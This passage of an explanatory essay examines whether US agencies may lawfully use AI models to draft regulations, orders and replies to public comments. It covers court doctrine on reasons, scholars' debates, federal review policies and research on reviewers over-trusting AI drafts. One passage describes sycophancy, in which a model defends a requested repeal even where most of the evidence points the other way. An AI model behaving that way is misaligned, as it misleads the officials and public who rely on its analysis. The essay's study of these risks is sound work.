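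The operator would have great trouble proving it. A judge would presume that she had considered the order, and the 1941 rule would normally prevent the operator's lawyers from asking her. The operator would need evidence such as an email telling staff to send out whatever the model produced. A chatbot's stray remark left in the published text would help only a little, since it would show careless proofreading but not who chose the deadline. The operator would probably do better to argue that the agency had not justified the deadline, because that doesn't depend on what she read.

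If the order also began "I find that these valves pose an imminent hazard," she would be making a statement about her own judgment, and it would be false if she had never considered the valves. The 1917 advice on farm loan bonds covered this situation, because the commissioner had to satisfy himself that the certificate was true before the bonds went out. A court would still presume that she had made the finding.

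Lawmakers and courts can make a signature prove more than this. A lawyer who signs a brief in federal court certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Since 2002, chief executives of public companies have had to certify that they have reviewed the financial reports they sign. No general law requires the same of officials who sign directives. If one did, the pipeline official could still sign without reading, but she would have made a false statement, which is easier to punish than inattention.

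## The duty to give reasons and the case against ghostwriting

A court would judge the pipeline agency's reasons for the valve deadline under two Supreme Court decisions. *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) confines courts to the reasons an agency gave when it acted, and *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) supplies the usual test of whether those reasons are good enough. In both cases, the justices did not consider who had written the reasons. Bridget Dooling argues that an agency breaks the law if it lets AI write its reasons.

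### The Chenery rule

In *Chenery*, the managers of a utility holding company bought preferred stock during its reorganization, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange it for shares in the new company as other holders could. The commission relied on old court decisions about the duties of people who manage other people's money, but the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not forbid the purchases. The government's lawyers also defended the order by citing the commission's experience with reorganizations, but the Court would not consider this because the commission had not relied on it. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the grounds for an agency's action must be "clearly disclosed and adequately sustained." The commission then reached the same result, this time explaining it by its experience, and the Court upheld its decision in 1947.

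The rule still decides major cases. In 2020 the Supreme Court set aside the first Trump administration's termination of Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals. The acting secretary of homeland security had ended the program with a short memo that did not explain why protection from deportation had to end along with work permits and other benefits. Her successor gave more reasons nine months later, but the Court refused to consider them.

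An agency that publishes a preamble drafted by a model adopts the model's arguments as its own reasons for the rule. If one of them turns out to be nonsense, the government's lawyers can't replace it with a better one in their brief, and the agency may have to start again.

The rule stops an agency from inventing reasons after it has acted but does little about reasons invented just before, and AI makes this gap easier to exploit. Officials can choose a repeal for political reasons and have a model write a respectable justification in an afternoon. If the model also recommended the repeal, its explanation may not reflect how it reached that recommendation, as Jones and Ünel point out in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* A court would normally accept the published reasons as the real ones unless challengers had evidence as strong as in the census case.

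### State Farm and the errors of LLMs

In 1977 the Carter administration required carmakers to install airbags or automatic seatbelts. Most carmakers planned to use automatic belts that passengers could detach. The Reagan administration repealed the requirement in 1981, reasoning that so many people would detach the belts that the rule might do little good. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the repeal was arbitrary because the administration had not even considered requiring airbags alone.

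Justice Byron White listed four ways an agency can act arbitrarily, and Ascher and Lewis write in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that these closely resemble the usual faults of LLMs.

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. An LLM absorbs assumptions from its training text, and whoever writes the prompt can add more. SweetREX's prompt counted it against a regulation if it held back innovation, whether or not the statute behind it had anything to do with innovation.
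- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. An LLM can work on only so much text at once (its context window), and the record behind a rule can run to tens of thousands of pages. Context windows have grown a lot, so a careless choice of inputs, such as SweetREX's list of statutes alone, is probably the greater danger now.
- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence. LLMs tend to agree with their users, a fault called sycophancy. A model that somebody has told to defend a repeal may well defend it even if most of the studies in the record point the other way.
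- Its explanation is too implausible to be a difference of opinion or a product of expertise. Hallucination is the obvious way to get there, since no expertise can rescue a safety limit based on a study that nobody conducted.

People make all of these mistakes too, and the Reagan administration made one of them. The list of LLM faults will also change as models improve. Ascher concedes in a later essay, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), that conventional wisdom about them quickly becomes stale.

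*State Farm* is a serious obstacle to mass deregulation, because an agency needs good reasons to repeal a rule as well as to issue one. In *State Farm and Making Deregulation Make Sense*, James Burnham, who was DOGE's general counsel for six months, asks the Supreme Court to narrow or overrule the decision. He thinks the Court reviewed the seatbelt repeal so closely only because the vehicle safety statute required it, and that agencies should face a lower standard when they lift burdens from people. His reading is hard to reconcile with *FCC v. Fox* (2009), in which Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court that the APA does not distinguish between an agency's first action and a later one undoing it. But Scalia also said that an agency need not prove a new policy better than the old one, so Burnham already has part of what he wants.

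### Rules, letters and presidential orders

How much an agency or a President has to explain depends on the kind of directive.

| Duty | Regulation | Individual decision letter | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a proposal, take comments and answer the significant ones | Yes, with narrow exceptions | Usually not | No |
| Give reasons | Yes, in a published statement | Yes, though often briefly | Only if a particular statute demands a finding |
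| Survive review for arbitrary action under the APA | Yes | Yes, if the court can hear the case | No, though the agency carrying out the order may have to |
| Stay within statutes and the Constitution | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In February 2025 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy sent a short letter to Governor Kathy Hochul of New York to rescind the agreement under which the state charges drivers to enter the busiest part of Manhattan. Judge Lewis Liman found the rescission arbitrary because Duffy had not engaged with the record and had offered only "conclusory statements," according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026).

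Agencies can also shorten the process for regulations. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) describes tactics that in many cases give a change legal effect before any court can review it. A court may later find the process unlawful, but by then companies may have had months of relief from a deadline.

Courts require very little explanation from presidents, even when a statute requires the President to make a finding. The immigration law behind the first Trump administration's travel ban let the President exclude foreigners if he found that their entry would harm the country. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court doubted that he had to explain this finding in enough detail for judges to review it.

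Burnham wants agencies to take advantage of this. The President can order the repeal of a regulation, as Trump did in 2025 with limits on showerhead water flow, and the agency can then give the order as its reason. Burnham calls this "a perfectly rational reason." *Sherley v. Sebelius* gives him some support, since the agency in that case did not have to answer comments attacking the President's policy. But the agency had published a proposal and taken comments, and a presidential order does not show that anyone weighed the factors Congress listed in a statute. If courts accepted Burnham's argument in full, a model could draft an order repealing a safety rule, the President could sign it, and nobody would have to explain why the rule was unnecessary.

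### Dooling's argument

Dooling (2025), in *Ghostwriting the Government*, uses "ghostwriting" for any text that one person prepares for issue under another's name. Her examples include a politician's speech, a student's purchased term paper, and a love letter by a hired poet. Much ghostwriting is harmless, but she argues that it becomes unlawful when the person whose name is on the text has a duty to reason.

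Dooling's argument begins with the claim that writing is part of thinking. In a shorter essay, *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, she gives the example of judges who are fairly sure how a case should come out but find that their first view "won't write" because the argument fails when they write it out. Someone who receives finished prose never has that experience. "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking," she writes. Legal scholars had explored the idea before, including Oldfather (2008), who wrote about judges in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*.

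Dooling then asks whether legislators, judges or regulators have the strongest legal duty to put reasons in writing. She expected it to be judges, but found that they often write opinions without any legal duty to do so. Regulators have the strongest duty, because of the APA and the cases under it.

She concludes from these two claims that an agency must not outsource the writing of its reasons. A regulatory preamble, or the analysis supporting it, should not come from a lobbyist, a contractor or a machine. Her objection to AI is therefore part of a broader objection to outside drafters, and it would apply even to a model that never made a factual error.

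Dooling also rejects the usual compromise, in which a model writes and a person corrects. She argues that editors are tempted to accept a draft's framing, especially when they are busy. An editor may fix a wrong number in a paragraph without noticing that the paragraph addresses the wrong question. Dooling therefore considers a "human in the loop" inadequate for writing reasons, and she is scathing about DOGE's plan to have lawyers spend 30 minutes on each proposed and final rule. Experiments can test whether reviewers actually accept a draft's framing.

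*Ticking the Boxes*, Tara Aida's contribution to the same symposium on AI and the APA on the Notice & Comment blog, explains what an agency might lose by using AI to answer public comments. A HUD employee told to rebut a comment may develop doubts while writing the rebuttal and raise them with the manager, whereas a model told to "rebut and reject all critical comments" will just do it. Aida imagines HUD using AI for a whole rulemaking, with one person reading each draft. The public would see detailed, individual replies and might think the agency unusually attentive, although nobody there had read even the best comments in full.

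Critics of the comment process would answer that agencies are often attached to their proposals long before anyone comments, so there is little open-mindedness to lose. Aida thinks the evidence on this is unclear. Courts have had to develop a test for when a final rule differs so much from the proposal that the agency must ask for comments again, which suggests that agencies sometimes change their minds.

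### The Cabinet secretary's staff

Washington has long tolerated ghostwriting. In 1949 the Supreme Court upheld the disbarment of a patent lawyer who had submitted a ghostwritten article as evidence. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, called ghostwriting "a type of counterfeiting which invites no defense," but asked whether anyone had ever been disciplined for it. Time magazine commented that ghostwriters were as much a part of modern government as the mimeograph machine.

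Dooling does not want to abolish ghostwriting inside agencies. She allows that a Cabinet secretary need not draft her own rules, because a rule is "the product of the agency writ large." Government could not function otherwise, but the concession creates a problem for her argument. A busy secretary who receives a finished draft will probably accept its framing, which is the danger Dooling sees in editing. If the secretary may sign anyway, it must be because somebody else in the agency reasoned through the problem while writing.

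A contractor, such as an economist at an outside firm writing a cost analysis, thinks while writing just as a civil servant would. Dooling can still object that the economist works for someone else. This is a good objection, and close to the D.C. Circuit's worry about outsiders in *U.S. Telecom*, but it concerns loyalty and responsibility and has little to do with the link between writing and thinking.

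Dooling can make both objections to AI drafting, since she classes the system as an outsider and nobody in the agency did the writing. The objection about thinking is still weaker than it looks. Suppose a government chemist spends a year reviewing studies of a solvent, settles on a limit and sets out her reasons in a four-page memo. She then has a model expand the memo into a sixty-page preamble and corrects the result. Dooling's rule against editing seems to forbid this, though the chemist worked out her reasons in writing before the model produced anything. Perhaps Dooling would count the memo as the writing that matters, but then a good deal of AI drafting would be lawful. Her rule may also allow a staff lawyer to paste most of a preamble together from old ones without thinking at all.

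A rule that agency staff must write the reasons themselves makes more sense as a precaution. A court can't observe whether anyone in an agency thought about a problem, but someone is more likely to have done so if staff had to write the reasons. A legislature could reasonably adopt such a rule. It is hard to argue that the APA already contains it, since the act requires an agency to publish a statement of its reasons and has no provision on who must write it.

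Her argument also does not extend to executive orders, because the APA does not require the President to give reasons. An order written entirely by AI might be a bad idea, but it would not breach the duty she relies on.

### Ascher and Lewis's minimum standards

Ascher and his colleague John Lewis accept that agencies may use AI to draft. They ask what existing law would require of an agency that did so, and consider the extreme case in which a model picks the action, defends it and answers the comments while officials approve everything. They think the law requires at least the following.

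Courts already require agencies to explain the computer models they use to forecast pollution or costs. An agency must set out a model's assumptions and methodology, defend them if someone challenges them, and know the model's limits. Ascher and Lewis infer that an agency using an LLM must likewise explain how it chose the system, what prompts it used, how it checked the output, and why it trusts the result.

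The leading case on responsibility is *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981). The EPA had used a computer model of the electric power industry to forecast the effects of different pollution limits for new coal plants. The Sierra Club and others challenged the limits it chose, but the D.C. Circuit upheld them. Judge Patricia Wald accepted that agencies need such models and named several "safety valves" for their use. The agency must disclose its data and assumptions, take comments on them and admit uncertainty, and responsibility for the policy must stay "with the agency rather than the computer."

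The EPA's model supplied forecasts and officials chose the limits, so Wald did not have to decide what would happen if a computer had chosen them. The model did not write the EPA's explanation either. The analogy to LLMs is therefore good where an agency relies on the output as a finding. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which excerpts a Bloomberg report, describes a generative AI tool that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal. If the agency relies on those labels, people should be able to ask how often the tool is wrong. A drafted paragraph is different because readers can check its argument and sources without knowing anything about the software.

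The agency must also deliberate. The APA allows it to adopt a rule only after considering "the relevant matter presented." According to Ascher and Lewis, DOGE's plan left 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated deregulatory proposal, and they doubt that this meets the requirement. Burnham seems to agree in principle. He thinks AI reduces the manpower rulemaking requires, but that agencies still need lawyers and policy experts "to do substantial work" after using it.

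Finally, the agency must consider the public's comments. The D.C. Circuit has warned that an official who depends on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach this duty, and a model's summary can be as skewed as a person's. DOGE's plan allowed about a hundredth of a second of human review per comment. Ascher and Lewis also suggest that the law against officials with closed minds could apply. They know of no challenger who has won on that ground, but they argue that a prompt can close a model's "mind" completely.

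In his later essay, Ascher compares LLMs to junior employees. They can do research, argue the other side and draft, but somebody has to check their work. He suggests an agency should use them only when checking takes clearly less effort than doing the work. A lawyer can easily check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one case, but would struggle to check the claim that it is consistent with every relevant precedent. Comment summaries fall in between, because the only sure way to check one is to read the comments. An agency could instead run the model on past rulemakings and compare the results with what staff found.

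Ascher admits that none of the risks is entirely new, since managers have always depended on fallible subordinates. He still thinks his approach rules out plans like the Transportation Department's, because a person can check only a limited amount of text in a day.

On the five-level scale of AI involvement, Dooling would object to a preamble at level 3, where staff substantially rewrite a model's draft. Ascher and Lewis probably would not, as long as the staff did the work. All three would condemn a preamble that went out after a quick read.

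### The defenders

Jack Jones and Burçin Ünel of the Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University, doubt that the APA restricts agencies' use of AI much. They argue that the act requires a final rule to be well supported, to respond to significant comments and to make sense. A court is unlikely to ask how the agency used AI if the rule does all this on its face, and will strike down a rule that doesn't, whoever drafted it. They see some added risk, though, because a judge already suspicious of a rule may become more so on learning that a model helped to justify it. They suggest an agency would be in a stronger legal position if it chose from three possible standards set out by a model than if it adopted the only standard the model proposed.

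This is probably the best prediction of what courts will do. It also addresses a common complaint. At a panel that Newhouse covered, Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute warned that advanced AI is a "black box" and that a court may be unable to tell how it reached a result. Courts have never been able to observe a secretary's reasoning directly either, and since the last *Morgan* case they have mostly refused to inquire into it.

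In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Cary Coglianese, who directs the Penn Program on Regulation, sees nothing inherently unlawful in an agency relying on a well-tested AI tool, even to help make policy. He thinks an agency would be acting arbitrarily if it deliberately refused to use a tool that demonstrably beat human judgment.

Coglianese leaves room for a tool that somebody has shown to work, but he does not think a general chatbot qualifies. He asked ChatGPT whether the EPA should tighten its air quality standard for ozone, and with further prompting it recommended lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60. The EPA could not lawfully adopt the new limit on that basis alone. It would have to review the health evidence and compare alternatives, including keeping the current limit. It also could not validate the answer by citing the model's track record, because the EPA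 basically sets one national standard per pollutant and there is no series of past answers to score. Dooling goes further and says that algorithms can't make value-laden policy choices at all.

According to Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, Adam Crews has a different warning for people who want to sue. He thinks today's judges will ask where the statute contains any new procedural requirement. Much of what courts require of agencies comes from decisions of the 1960s and 1970s. Advocates hope to base a duty to disclose AI use on one of these, *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), but a court that disliked the argument might overrule the case instead. This is a problem for Dooling, whose proposed duty rests more on case law than on the statute's text. Ascher and Lewis are less exposed, because they can point to the word "consideration"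 in the act.

### Caputo's Scrutable State

Nicholas Caputo of Johns Hopkins University is more hopeful than any of these writers about what AI could do for accountability. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), he began to work out when to hand governing tasks to AI and when to keep people involved. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement: AI and the Scrutable State* (2026), he applies administrative history to the problem.

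Caputo starts with the creation of the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate railroads. Government needed experts to deal with new technology, but judges, Congress and the public could not easily follow what the experts were doing. He calls this the "capability-accountability trap." Courts responded by demanding records and reasons, and these demands accumulated. In 2024 the EPA finished a three-year revision of one number, its limit on fine soot particles. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble, although the APA requires only a "concise" statement.

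He uses "scrutable" to mean that outsiders can understand why the government did something and identify who was responsible. He thinks AI could make this much easier, because judges and citizens could use it to search a huge record and test an agency's assumptions. This is a fair answer to Aida's worry that AI makes official prose easy to produce, since the prose would also become easier to check. A reader with a good model could find an invented study or an unanswered comment in minutes.

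In return, agencies would accept three new rules:

- For each AI system behind a decision, the agency would add a "Model and System Dossier" to the record, covering the system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions.
- If an update changed a system so much that it in effect amended the rule the system applies, the agency would have to go through a new procedure.
- Courts would defer to an agency that had audited its AI against set standards, where they once deferred to its expertise.

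An audit works best for a system that performs the same task thousands of times, such as sorting claims, because the agency can measure its errors. It is much less useful for a single preamble, for the reason Coglianese gives about ozone. Even a perfect audit would not satisfy Dooling, who objects that nobody in the agency wrote the reasons. But a dossier would at least show that an agency had used a model, which outsiders often can't find out now.

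### No ruling yet on an AI-written rule

No court appears to have ruled on a challenge to a regulation on the ground that AI wrote its reasons. In August 2026, former federal officials were still describing such a ruling to Bloomberg as a risk. The closest decision is McMahon's in the humanities grants case, which concerned letters, not a regulation, and left the APA claim undecided. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, reads the decision to mean that LLMs are tools and that an agency must answer for how it uses them. That is consistent with *Costle* but doesn't settle whether an agency may use an LLM to write its reasons.

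The first case may take a while because a challenger would need to know that AI was involved. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and the Administrative Procedure Act*, Dooling and Ascher mention a final rule in which the Department of Veterans Affairs implied that it had used AI but declined to disclose how. Under Ascher and Lewis's standard, that refusal could be a defect in itself if the department had relied on the system's output. Jones and Ünel would expect a court to read the rule and inquire no further if it held up. Dooling would want to know who wrote the preamble, which a court would normally have no way to find out.

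## Whether human review works

Federal policy lets agencies draft with AI as long as a person checks the result. Agencies rely on this check to keep a directive their own, though Dooling thinks editing a model's draft is no substitute for writing one. The check works only if reviewers notice what is wrong with a draft.

### The review rules in force

The main rule for federal agencies is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum that OMB issued as M-25-21. Its safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, people's rights, their access to housing or credit, or their safety. An agency has to test such a system before using it and write an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews. It must then monitor the system,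 train the people who operate it, and, when appropriate, offer a human review to anyone the decisions hurt. It also has to ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases," though OMB does not define "suitable."

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements in writing, and small pilot programs are exempt. One official must sign to accept the risk of each high-impact system as a whole, but nobody signs for what the system contributes to a particular directive. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an unchecked draft probably can't sue over a breach.

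These safeguards don't apply to most drafting, because OMB treats writing first drafts as an everyday use of AI. SweetREX is a harder case. OMB states that a system can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision, so a tool that recommends which housing regulations to delete could well qualify. But OMB also notes that AI can contribute to an important decision without being a principal basis for it. HUD could argue that this describes SweetREX, because agency staff make every decision in the process shown in DOGE's slides. An agency therefore has a better argument for skipping the safeguards if it claims that its reviewers play a large part in its decisions.

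Some agencies have gone further than OMB, whose safeguards don't cover ordinary memos and reports. The Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, signed in February 2026, makes human review "required practice" for all AI output that goes into official documents. Yet the department describes drafting with off-the-shelf tools as generally routine and low-risk, and it gives little advice on how to review. It advises employees to ask the model for its references, check its answers against independent sources, and read critically for bias. The policy has no rule on who should review a document, what they need to know about the subject, or how long they should spend on it, so an employee could skim a forty-page draft and still appear to have complied. The department also suggests exploring rewards for managers' "responsible risk acceptance that accelerates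 progress," but not for catching errors.

### Experiments on reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly in cockpits and hospitals. A 2010 review of that research, summarized in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to attend to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on AI risks, concludes that the bias persists with newer AI tools and that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

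According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which people miss a problem that the system didn't flag. A lawyer who leaves a wrong deadline in a draft rule makes an error of commission. If she doesn't notice that the draft never considers small businesses, she makes an error of omission, which is probably harder to avoid because nothing on the page looks wrong.

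*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how often experts give up a correct judgment. Pathology specialists estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 AI-supported assessments, they switched to the system's answer on whether the share was above 25 percent. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7 percent of the 560. Time pressure made such mistakes larger but not more frequent.

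Seven percent understates how often the specialists made this mistake when the system's advice was wrong, because the 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right and the mistake was impossible. The specialists had also formed an opinion before they saw the system's. *Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide first is a known way to reduce over-reliance, and a lawyer who opens a finished draft usually hasn't formed an opinion beforehand.

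Reviewers using DOGE's spreadsheet saw the software's recommendation and rationale before making their own judgment. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, though they help when checking an answer is easier than working it out alone. The software also picked out the most relevant passages of the statutes, so a reviewer could quickly check whether a quoted passage required the regulation, but finding out whether some other statute required it would have taken much more work.

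Drafts can also change what reviewers think. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment, run before ChatGPT-style assistants were common in offices, in which 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had configured to favor one side. Independent judges found that the assistant's opinion had affected the posts, and the writers' own answers in a later survey shifted too.

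*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation of how this happens. People writing with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they focused on judging its suggestions and could judge only the ideas it offered. The study does not strictly establish cause and effect, and it concerns suggestions that appear while people write. It still supports Dooling's worry about framing better than the pathology experiment does. A HUD lawyer might agree with every sentence of a preamble that presents a rule as a question of paperwork costs, and never ask what happens to tenants without the rule.

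Reviewers may also delegate the checking to a model. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes a randomized experiment at ICML, a large machine learning conference, that assigned some paper reviewers to a permissive policy on LLM use and others to a stricter one. In a survey afterwards, 22.5 percent of those under the stricter policy admitted using LLMs against the rules, often because of their workload or because they weren't sure what was allowed. Detection software rated only 52.2 percent of the reviews under that policy as human-written. Such software makes mistakes, but the true share of rule-breakers may well be higher than 22.5 percent.

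The permissive policy made reviews 5.5 to 7 percent longer and hardly affected which papers the conference accepted, so reviewing with an LLM isn't necessarily worse. However, "human review" may not be an accurate description of it. Government lawyers have more to lose by breaking a rule than conference reviewers do, but they also have too much to read.

Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial in which civil servants or government lawyers review AI-drafted directives. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) comes fairly close to their work. It compared an LLM-assisted analysis of public opinion with reports by human analysts, and used interviews with experts to evaluate the method. The LLM-assisted analysis was faster and recovered many of the same main themes, but its summaries were not always reliable. These results are useful for sorting public comments, but they don't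 show whether a busy official would spot the unreliable summaries. An agency could test that cheaply by planting errors in drafts and counting how many its reviewers find.

### DOGE's time allowances

A slide in *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* includes estimates by DOGE of how long lawyers would need for each section of a regulation, with and without DOGE's software.

| Task | Lawyers alone | Lawyers with AI |
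|---|---|---|
| Draft the proposal documents | 10 hours | 30 minutes |
| Analyze and answer more than 100,000 comments | 10 hours | 12 minutes |
| Draft the final rule | 10 hours | 30 minutes |

Ascher and Lewis took the 12 minutes as the time for reviewing a proposal. On this slide, the 12 minutes are for the comments, and a proposal gets 30 minutes.

Lawyers who spent 12 minutes on 100,000 comments would have 0.0072 seconds for each, which critics round to a hundredth of a second and which is too little time to read them. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 3,000 words in 12 minutes, enough for a short summary of the main arguments. If the comments averaged only 100 words, reading them all would take one person about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work.

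DOGE's figure for lawyers working alone is also unrealistic. Ten hours for 100,000 comments is about a third of a second each. DOGE may have averaged over many sections with few comments, or guessed.

DOGE allotted 30 minutes per section for a proposal or final rule, which is enough time to read 7,500 words. The preamble to a major rule can run to 60,000 words, which would take four hours to read once without looking up any citations. A rule that changed eight sections would get four hours, just enough for that one reading.

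Most repeals would be much shorter. If HUD deleted an obsolete reporting form in a two-page notice, a lawyer could check every sentence in half an hour. But the same half hour would apply to a more consequential rule that drew 100,000 comments.

Other figures suggest how quickly DOGE expected people to work. Committee to Unleash Prosperity's *AI Tool Will Help DOGE Eat Federal Regulations*, a newsletter item by a group that favors deregulation, estimated that reviewing 100,000 regulations the old way would take 3.6 million hours, or 36 hours each. The software would cut that time by 93 percent, to about two and a half hours per regulation. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about DOGE and AI* (2025) quotes the Washington Post's report that the tool had completed decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations in under two weeks. A single reviewer working ten eight-hour days would have had less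 than four and a half minutes for each section. Ten reviewers would have had about 45 minutes, so the figure means little without the number of people who took part.

According to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, a HUD employee who reviewed the AI tool's output found that it had misinterpreted complex legal language. That employee evidently knew the law well enough to disagree. A reviewer who lacked that knowledge or was short of time would have found it easier to select "agree."

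### Ascher's rules for managers

In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher compares LLMs to junior employees and so treats review as a management problem. He thinks an agency's capacity to check AI output should be the "rate-limiting factor" in how much it uses. If the staff can properly review three AI-drafted rules a month, the agency should produce only three, even if the model could write more.

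Reviewers would reach the limit quickly. The Transportation Department wanted draft rules in 20 minutes. At that rate, one user could produce 24 in an eight-hour day. A person can read only two 60,000-word preambles in that time, so twelve people would have to read all day to keep up, without checking anything. Most rules are shorter, but drafting would still be much faster than reading.

He also wants the amount of review to depend on the harm a mistake could do. A model's list of background reading needs little review, but senior staff should do a second review of anything that directly shapes a regulation. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, he suggests asking more than once. If the answers differ, that is a warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because a model can repeat the same mistake. Reviewers should also see the prompts. A lawyer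 who knows that somebody asked for "the best case for repeal" will read the result with more suspicion than one who receives it as a neutral analysis.

Ascher's strictest rule is to use a model only where checking its work is clearly easier than doing the work. This fits the experimental finding that people rely on AI more sensibly when checking is easy. The rule could exclude a good deal of rulemaking if Skerry is right about records built by a model. She argues that staff would have to verify every item in such a record and then look for what the model left out, which would probably take longer than having experts build the record themselves. Her argument seems right for the evidence behind a new safety standard but less convincing for a preamble drafted from a record that staff already know, because they can recognize an omission without searching for it.

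*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a set of recommendations for policymaking, puts more trust in review. It rates drafting as perhaps what LLMs currently do best in this field, and expects them to find patterns across more documents than a team could read and present them in a form that people can review. But a team that can't read all the documents can review only the patterns and a selection of the sources.

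Staff who check a random sample of public comments can detect frequent model errors but will probably miss a single important comment. Suppose an agency has 100,000 comments and staff read 500 at random, which would take a little over three hours at 100 words each. If the model has miscategorized 5 percent of comments, they should find about 25 mistakes, enough to reveal a problem. But if only one engineer has written to say that a required valve fails in cold weather, the chance that the comment is in the sample is one in 200. Ascher suggests checking the model's summaries against comments that staff have independently judged significant. That helps only if staff have another way to find the engineer's comment, such as reading everything from people and organizations with technical expertise.

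### Officials already sign what they have not read

Well before LLMs existed, agency heads signed long rules without reading them, and courts accepted it. Newhouse quotes Coglianese's recollection that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories. The senior officials who relied on those piles hadn't read the comments either. The critics whom Aida discusses would point out that human drafting doesn't guarantee an open mind. On this view, it is unfair to hold AI drafts to a standard of review that human drafts never met.

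The objection defeats any rule that the signatory must read everything herself, but it is much weaker against a rule that somebody competent must. A contractor who clipped comments had to read them well enough to sort them, and he could tell someone if a letter was alarming. The staff lawyer who wrote a preamble could explain to the secretary why paragraph 40 was there. With a model's draft, the reviewer may be the only person to read the text, so her mistakes matter more than those of a supervisor reading a colleague's work.

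Review also gets harder as the number of rules grows. When people wrote every rule, drafting time limited how many a secretary had to sign. An agency that uses AI to triple its output with the same staff has to read faster or leave more unread, even if the model makes no more mistakes per page than a person would.

Better models would make fewer mistakes, and at some point an unread AI draft might be more accurate than a carefully reviewed human one. Reviewers might then become less attentive, since a person who finds nothing wrong in fifty drafts is unlikely to read the fifty-first closely. Less attentive review may be acceptable for spelling, citations and arithmetic if the drafts are more accurate overall. But greater accuracy doesn't help with choices such as how much risk to allow or which businesses to exempt, because a draft can be free of errors and still contain a policy that no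 official chose.

Agencies could make reviewers more careful by making them answerable for specific parts of a document. Neither OMB nor the Interior Department requires reviewers to record what they checked. In the pipeline example, the staff lawyer checked the citations but missed the paragraph on valves, and only the agency head signed the order. If the lawyer had been required to sign a list of the requirements she had compared with the engineers' advice, the valve deadline would have been missing from it, and the agency head could have asked about the omission before signing the order.

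## What the Federal Register requires and what it leaves out

After review, the government usually has to print executive orders and regulations in the Federal Register, its daily official journal. In 1934 the lawyer Erwin Griswold complained in the *Harvard Law Review* that executive orders had the force of law but came out on single sheets of paper, "fragile and easily lost," as White recounts. Congress passed the Federal Register Act the next year. Since then it has been fairly easy to find out what the government ordered, when, and in whose name, but much harder to find out how the text was written.

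### An executive order on its way to print

Suppose the Energy Department wants an executive order telling agencies to speed up pipeline permits, and one of its lawyers uses an AI model to draft it. The draft would follow the procedure President Kennedy set in *Executive Order 11030* (1962), which is written for proposals that start in an agency. The agency's head or another authorized officer signs a letter to OMB explaining the draft and how it relates to existing laws and orders. After OMB and then the Attorney General review the draft, the Office of the Federal Register, part of the National Archives, checks it for clerical errors and sends it to the President.

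The formal requirements are modest. A draft must have a suitable title, cite the authority behind it, and follow the government's style manual. Other provisions cover margins and the spelling of place names.

A draft can bypass most of this route. In urgent cases the Attorney General can send it straight to the President. A draft that OMB or the Attorney General disapproves can still go to the President with a statement of the reasons. An order also seems to keep its legal force if a step is skipped. The first travel ban of 2017 apparently never reached OMB, and the government enforced it until courts blocked it on other grounds. Critics found numbering errors in the January 2025 orders that the Office of the Federal Register is supposed to catch. Trump signed so many orders that week that the office may well not have seen them beforehand.

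After the President signs, the White House sends the office the original. According to the Federal Register's website, publication takes at least a day and typically several. The National Archives must keep the original permanently. Readers of the printed order see its title, the authority it cites and the President's name. They would not learn that the order began in the Energy Department, because that information is in the letter to OMB, which nobody has to publish.

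### A regulation on its way to print

Suppose the pipeline safety agency turns its emergency order on valves into a permanent regulation. Its engineers recommend giving operators 180 days to replace a corroded valve, but the model writes 18 and nobody notices.

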